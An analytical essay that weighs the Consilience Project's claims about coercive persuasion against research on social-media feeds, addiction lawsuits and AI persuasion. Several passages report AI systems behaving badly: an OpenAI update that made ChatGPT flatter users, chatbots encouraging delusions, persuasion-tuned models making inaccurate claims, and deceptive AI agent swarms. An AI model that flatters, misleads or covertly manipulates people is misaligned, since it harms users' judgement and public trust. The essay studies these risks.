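The Project bases its account of coercion on the work of two researchers. One of them, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, interviewed 25 Westerners whom China had imprisoned and 15 Chinese who had fled the "thought reform" of the early communist years. He found that places practising thought reform shared eight features. Those in charge control all communication, stage events that seem to come from a higher power, demand impossible purity, and extract confessions that they can use later. They also treat their doctrine as sacred science, reduce hard questions to stock phrases, put doctrine above personal experience, and decide who has a right to exist. The Project sees the stock phrases, which Lifton called "thought-terminating clichés", all over social media, where people win approval by repeating them.

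The psychologist Margaret Singer worked with American soldiers who had been prisoners in the Korean War, and she later studied cults. Her six conditions of thought reform are the closest thing the Project has to a test for coercion.

| Singer's condition | How far a feed that the user can close meets it |
|---|---|
| Control a person's time and surroundings | It can take up hours a day, but cannot control where someone lives, eats or sleeps |
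| Create powerlessness, fear and dependency, and offer models of the new behaviour | Frightening posts and people to imitate are common; dependency varies greatly between users |
| Use rewards and punishments to suppress old behaviour | Likes and public shaming can do this, though they come mostly from other users |
| Use rewards and punishments to produce the behaviour that leaders want | The company wants more use and more clicks, and seldom wants a particular belief |
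| Build a closed system of logic in which doubters blame themselves | Some online groups do this, but an ordinary feed also carries outside views |
| Keep people unaware that someone plans to change them | Users can't see how the ranking works, though many know that it aims to keep them watching |

An ordinary feed comes closest to meeting Singer's conditions on rewards and hidden methods. It fails on leadership. Singer's list includes both a leadership and an agenda, and the Project half concedes the point when it says that the process usually runs "without any centralized authority or plan". A closed extremist group that has a leader, meets on a platform and tells members to cut off their families could meet most of the conditions, but the group would be doing the coercing, not the platform.

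Even in the camps, thought reform worked less well than its reputation suggests. Lifton judged that it had largely failed to turn his Western subjects into lasting communists. Of the American prisoners in Korea, more than 4,000 went home and 21 refused. The 21 went to China, though the Project says they went to North Korea. The paper also dates Lifton's interviews to the Cultural Revolution, which began five years after he published his book.

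Singer applied these ideas to cults, which led to a long dispute. In the 1980s she chaired a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion for the American Psychological Association (APA). In a memorandum of 11 May, the APA (1987) rejected the task force's report for lacking "scientific rigor" and an "evenhanded critical approach". One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. Another, Jeffrey Fisher, said that no good data existed and that the report drew conclusions its evidence didn't support.

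Singer's defenders point to a later passage of the memorandum, where the board said it lacked the information to take a position. Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, argue that the APA therefore rejected a report, not the theory. They accuse Massimo Introvigne, a prominent critic of brainwashing theories, of omitting this passage when he claimed that the APA had declared the theories unscientific. They are right about the memorandum. The APA had also joined a legal brief against the theory in February 1987 and withdrawn from it in March. But Fowler and Bigg (1989), writing for the APA, said it withdrew for procedural reasons and never found the brief inaccurate. It is fair to conclude that nobody had shown the theory to be true, even of closed religious groups.

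US courts have been willing to consider claims of deception but wary of claims about mind control. In 1988 California's Supreme Court ruled 6 to 1 that two former members of the Unification Church could sue the church for fraud, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. They said recruiters had denied belonging to the church and then used "mind-control" techniques on them. The alleged lie was central because it meant the recruits had not knowingly agreed to those techniques.

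The Project asks whether protesters who broke the law under the influence of social media should be held responsible. In *US v. Fishman* (1990), a federal court in California faced a similar question. Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, pleaded insanity and wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The court excluded their evidence on thought reform because scientists in the relevant fields did not generally accept it, and later courts cited the decision.

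### Leaving the feed

The *Fishman* ruling also quotes a more useful test from the psychologist Edgar Schein. He applied the term "coercive persuasion" to any case in which "physical, social or psychological forces" keep a person from leaving the situation. No physical force keeps users on social media, but there is good evidence that social and psychological forces do.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average they wanted $59 to quit on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to quit. Many were using a service they wished didn't exist, because their friends were on it. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some to cut their use and gave some a tool to limit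 it. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of social media use.

So the Project has a case that platforms reduce people's control over their time. That claim is much weaker than the paper's, since someone who can't stop scrolling may still reject most of what they see. Whether feeds also change what people think is a separate question that experiments can test.

### Do feeds polarize people?

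The Consilience Project says in its glossary that ranking software causes polarization. The software promotes posts that reinforce a user's existing views and filters out opposing ones, because this keeps people on the site, and their views become more extreme as a result.

Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several large experiments with outside academics, and they published the first results in 2023. In one, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested almost exactly this mechanism. For three months they cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources in some Facebook users' feeds from about 54 per cent to 36 per cent. Among 23,377 users, this made no measurable difference to eight outcomes, including ideological extremity, dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations,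 which is less than 2.5 points on a 100-point scale where people's answers typically vary by 20 points.

In a study of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with one that showed the newest posts first, also for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports the Project's account of attention capture. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization didn't measurably change. Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Among some 35,000 participants, the effect on polarization was close to zero.

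Meta had made emergency changes to its feed during the same period, so the comparison group wasn't using the normal product. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues estimated that views of untrustworthy news fell by about a quarter after those changes. An earlier experiment by Allcott and others, with about 1,700 people before the 2018 midterms, had found a larger effect. Those who left Facebook for four weeks became less polarized on political issues by 0.16 standard deviations, though they also knew less about the news.

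Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find that ranking changes attitudes, and neither needed the company's cooperation. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that used a language model to spot posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People whose extension moved such posts down the feed felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more of them felt about 2.5 points colder. The researchers compared these shifts to roughly three years of change in such feelings in the US population. Nobody has shown how long the effect lasts.

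In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks, in a study published in *Nature* in 2026. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Moving the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. Neither switch significantly affected how much people disliked the other party. The Project's mechanism doesn't predict this result, in which a feed moved opinions in one direction instead of driving two camps apart. Such a shift may be more worrying for a democracy than polarisation, because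 a platform's owner could choose the direction.

All these experiments could still miss an effect on society as a whole. Suppose that a person's hostility to the other party is

H = a + bx + cX

where x is 1 if that person uses a ranked feed and 0 if not, and X is the share of the whole country that does. An experiment compares people with x = 1 and x = 0 in the same country at the same time. X is the same for both groups, so the comparison reveals only b. Abolishing ranked feeds everywhere, if everyone now uses one, would change hostility by b + c. The experiments could correctly find that b is near zero while c is large.

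Politicians and journalists could produce such an effect by adapting to what the ranking promotes, since their behaviour affects people who have never opened the app. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook documents about a 2018 ranking change that favoured posts with many comments and reshares. According to one document, a Polish party said the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. The new follows on X persisted, which suggests that effects may also build up over years.

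This possibility means the Project's claim could still be true, but it isn't evidence for the claim, and comparisons between countries count against a simple version of it. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured dislike between parties' supporters in 12 rich democracies over four decades. That dislike rose fastest in the United States but fell in six of the countries, even though social media spread in all 12. If ranked feeds do divide societies, the effect must depend heavily on a country's parties, news media and electoral system.

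### The designers in court

The Project also asks whether the technologists who built these systems are culpable. For years this was hard to test under US law, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Lawyers for young users therefore sued over the products' design, arguing that the companies had deliberately made them addictive.

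The case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, was the first of these to reach a verdict. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming her and awarded $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed, disputing the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

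In August Meta ended a federal trial by agreeing to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. This is about one month of the company's 2025 revenue. Meta also agreed to set a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. These changes address two of the Project's main complaints about phones, that they are always present and apply social pressure. They also show that governments can still make the largest platforms change their products, which the Project doubted in the companion essay.

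Most of the other cases that were due for trial have settled too. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) explains that judges had chosen a few test cases to learn how juries would treat thousands of similar claims, and they learn less with each settlement. A settlement is not an admission of liability and sets no precedent. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that one feature harmed her. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of an enormous award.

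The Los Angeles verdict partly answers the Project's question about culpability. The jury held two companies, though no individual designers, responsible for how their products affected a child. The jury did not have to decide whether K.G.M.'s beliefs were her own. A manufacturer can be liable for a harmful product even if the user bought it freely, so the plaintiffs could win without proving undue influence.

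## What remedies do the essays propose, and does AI help or defeat them?

The remedies the Consilience Project proposes are mostly broader than Meta's settlement with the states, which set exact rules for particular features. Some would change culture, some would change institutions and business models, and others depend on new software.

| Remedy | Who would carry it out | Method | How to tell if it worked |
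|---|---|---|---|
| A new cultural enlightenment | Nobody in particular | A movement that values reasoning and open dialogue | No measure |
| Skilled good faith communication | Anyone | Slowly finding interests that opponents share | Whether both sides want to keep talking |
| "Demilitarized zones" for discussion | Nobody in particular, though schools and civic groups could | People commit beforehand to learning | Surveys before and after |
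| Open public data | Governments and companies | Publish the data behind official claims | Whether outsiders can repeat the analysis |
| Access to one's own profile | Platforms | Open the profiling software to users | Whether users change their settings or habits |
| Profit separated from attention capture | Nobody in particular | Not specified | Where the company's income comes from |
| AI that organises public knowledge | Builders of new platforms | Collect what people know and make it searchable, with open algorithms | Accuracy, and agreement between opposing camps |

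### Culture first

The Project argues that new institutions can only grow out of a cultural movement. Without one, Schmachtenberger said on The Jim Rutt Show, a few people would use powerful technology to impose those institutions on everyone else. The worry is fair, but the plan is circular, because the public would already need better sensemaking to build the movement that is supposed to improve it.

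The Project's more practical advice is to practise a "non-naive" good faith, which treats conflict as real and doesn't trust proven liars. The aim is to keep communication possible even if nobody agrees, starting from shared interests as basic as survival. The Project deliberately gives no method, because manipulators would copy any recognised routine, but without a method the skill is hard to teach or test.

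The political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues have tried something close to a demilitarized zone. In 2019 they brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend, gave them balanced briefing papers and had them discuss policy in moderated groups. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Erik Santoro and David Broockman tested more casual contact by pairing supporters of opposing parties for video calls. Those who talked about their perfect day felt warmer towards the other side, but the effect had mostly gone three months later. The Texas format works better but reaches only a few hundred people at a time.

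### Data, profiles and profit

The Project argues that officials and the media can cherry-pick figures as long as they control access to them, and that complexity no longer justifies withholding public data. Governments could act on this now. The European Medicines Agency, for example, began publishing companies' clinical reports in 2016. But open data can mislead. Anyone can search the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts unverified reports of whatever happened after a vaccination. During the pandemic, campaigners presented deaths reported there as deaths caused by the vaccines. Readers still need someone they trust to explain the figures, so publishing the data does not solve the original problem.

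The Project also wants users to see the profiles that platforms build of them. European law has given people a right to their personal data since 2018, so it's clear who would carry out this remedy and how. Many users would learn something from it, since the Pew Research Center found in 2018 that 74 per cent of American Facebook users didn't know the site kept a list of their interests for advertisers. But seeing the profile wouldn't break their habit of using the platform, and the students who would have paid to remove TikTok from their college already knew what they disliked about it.

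The essays call for separating profit from attention capture but don't explain how to do it. If companies charged for subscriptions instead of selling advertising, they would still have an incentive to please their users. In April 2025, when ChatGPT carried no advertising, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the chatbot flatter people, and admitted that the company had relied too much on users' short-term feedback.

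### What the essays expected of AI

The essays appeared before ChatGPT and mostly treated AI as a weapon. The Project described "cyborg armies", in which one worker runs dozens or hundreds of fake accounts, many of them automated. It imagined virtual-reality news feeds that deliver political messages through the simulated image of a best friend or dead father. It also described a more distant prospect of "automated computational brainwashing, psychologically irresistible, and delivered at scale", though it called this science fiction.

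The false accounts and simulated people are now in use. In January 2024 an Indian party, the DMK, showed its supporters a video of a simulated M. Karunanidhi, its former leader, who had died in 2018, praising his son's government. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts OpenAI's October 2026 report that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Virtual reality has mattered much less, and the strongest evidence of AI persuasion comes from text conversations.

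### How chatbots persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and their results were compared with a control group's. Of eight strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a danger the Project stresses, added only about 0.4 points.

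The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial one. Safeguards on commercial models therefore can't stop people from using the technique on other models.

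Telling the models to persuade with facts also made them less accurate. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other strategies. The errors didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent information produced more errors but no more persuasion. They look like a by-product of making so many claims.

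In a later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI sent 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's suspicion that their partner was lying was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

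These results support the Project's view that partial truths matter more than outright lies. They also resemble one of the bad faith strategies the Project describes, burying a simple point under complicated information. But they don't support the prediction of irresistible brainwashing. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

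In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether talking with an AI changed voters' support for candidates, in experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the AI's candidate moved by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

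### Whether anyone is listening

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They said that falsehoods were already plentiful and that most of the audience for them was a small minority who distrust mainstream institutions. Making more falsehoods, or making them look better, would therefore not increase demand or give people more time to read. Evidence from the 2024 elections largely supported this argument. Meta reported that AI material made up less than 1 per cent of the election-related misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

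Campaigns have used AI far more since then. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million before the November 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The spending reflects the campaigns' effort but doesn't measure how many votes the advertisements changed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

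A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. Suppose a campaign gets 1 per cent of the electorate to have a conversation as effective as those in the 2026 study. Average opinion would move by 0.01 × 12.9, or about 0.13 points, at first, and by only 0.02 points after several months. If 40 per cent of the electorate already consulted a chatbot that argued as effectively for one side, the shift after several months would be 0.4 × 1.9, or about 0.76 points.

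So the sceptics' argument applies well to outsiders who must compete for attention, but much less well to companies whose assistants people already consult. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise warn that power could shift to the suppliers of persuasive AI, who decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. Owners of ranked feeds have a similar power.

Swarms are another possible way around the problem of reach. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied voices, adapt to people's responses, and work across platforms with little human oversight. Unlike an older botnet, which repeats one message, a swarm could place different characters in different communities and have them all seem to reach the same conclusion independently. People reasonably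 treat agreement between independent sources as evidence, and Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes independence. Swarms could also publish material for the web crawlers that collect training data, and so influence the AI assistants people consult.

The paper, which *Science* published in 2026, makes a forecast and a policy argument but reports no experiment. It acknowledges that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions. It recommends looking for suspicious coordination, which avoids making anyone the judge of what is true. But attackers can imitate a real grassroots movement, and users may wrongly accuse real people of being bots. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could restore the balance, because they would have to deceive people too.

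### AI as an aid to public reasoning

The Project hoped for social media that would use AI to organise what the public knows, with public metadata and open-source algorithms. The nearest thing in wide use is Community Notes on X, where users write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. Its published algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

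rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates notes. The software infers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ from the pattern of ratings. They place the user and the note on a scale that often resembles left and right. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its high ratings, and the note's own score, *i*ₙ, stays low. A note normally needs a score of about 0.40 to appear.

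Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but by only about 12 per cent over a post's whole life, because most sharing happens before the note arrives. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90 per cent of the notes submitted up to March 2025 never appeared. Since July 2025 X has let AI programs draft notes, while people still rate them. That should make notes faster to write, but it can't make opposing camps agree on them.

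In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a system for helping small groups find agreement. Members write down their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticise it and the model revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were other participants, though, not professionals.

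The Habermas Machine also conflicts with the essays, which count seeking agreement without mutual understanding as bad faith. It is designed to find the statement that most people will endorse, and the group's members never have to talk to each other.

Simpler tools have reached more people. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Warren County, Kentucky, proposed ideas for its future and voted on each other's, and Google's software summarised the results. More than 2,000 ideas won at least 80 per cent agreement, but the participants were self-selected, and ideas for improving a county are easier to agree on than abortion policy. In Japan, Team Mirai, a party that grew out of an AI-assisted candidacy for governor of Tokyo, won 11 lower-house seats in 2026, according to *Synthetic political actors* (2026). The result shows that voters like the idea, but not that it improves decisions.

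Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 American believers in conspiracy theories explain their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to it over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect persisted two months later. But in a 2026 study Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against theories that people were unsure about, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, so truth has an advantage only if the operator gives that instruction. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (2026) describes a voter-information tool that relies on prompts to reduce bias and error, and an operator with other aims could rewrite those prompts in minutes.

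### A chatbot that shows every sign of good faith

In a hypothetical example not taken from the essays, a town is about to vote on a new quarry. The public library offers residents a chatbot that explains the plans, and the quarry company offers another under a neutral name. By default, both chatbots welcome objections, state the other side's case fairly, admit uncertainty, provide evidence and never run out of time, so they show nearly every sign of good faith on the Project's list.

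Suppose that 60 per cent of honest people restate an opponent's case fairly, and 20 per cent of manipulators do. Hearing someone do it then multiplies the odds that they are honest by 60/20, or three. If both chatbots do it 95 per cent of the time, the multiplier is 95/95, or one, and the resident has learned nothing. Chatbots have made the faking that the Project warned of almost effortless.

The Project's test for education works better here because it concerns the chatbot's relationship with its user rather than its manner. One can ask whether the chatbot makes its user less dependent, shows its sources, and has someone behind it who answers for mistakes. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured dependence among nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than other students, but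 did 17 per cent worse once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the same model can pass or fail this part of the test depending on how the chatbot is designed.

Citing sources helps the town's residents less than it seems to, because the quarry company's chatbot could cite real studies and omit the unfavourable ones. It is easier to check who is responsible for what a chatbot says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The residents can't hold the quarry company to account like this until they know that it runs the chatbot.

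### From attention to attachment

Zak Stein, a philosopher of education quoted in the Project's third propaganda essay, shares this concern about dependence. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, he argues that AI companions exploit the system that bonds people to parents, partners and friends. He calls this "attachment hacking" and considers it more dangerous than attention capture. He worries less about the widely reported cases of delusion and suicide than about the possibility that millions of people will come to prefer machines for intimacy. He has founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition to study the problem.

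Evidence of severe harm to some chatbot users is growing. Stanford SPIRALS, a research group, ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. It found that chatbots don't respond reliably to people in crisis and can encourage delusions. It is unclear how common such harm is. OpenAI estimated that more than a million people, about 0.15 per cent of its users at the time, show suicidal intent each week, but many of them may have been suicidal before they opened the app.

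Stein's broader claim has less support. In a four-week study of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, those who used ChatGPT most reported more loneliness and dependence, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Stein also hypothesizes that long conversations with a chatbot can cause psychosis-like states by disturbing "mirror neuron activity", but neuroscientists still dispute what mirror neurons contribute to understanding other people.

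His design rules are more specific than most of the essays' remedies. An AI tutor should teach its subject and not give advice about life, and it should be less engaging than real people. If a child does well, the tutor should report this to the teacher, who gives the praise. Therapy software should use structured exercises and not simulate affection. A regulator could check a product against most of these rules. The Center for Humane Technology accepts that the rules would make AI companions less profitable, so companies are unlikely to adopt them unless forced to.
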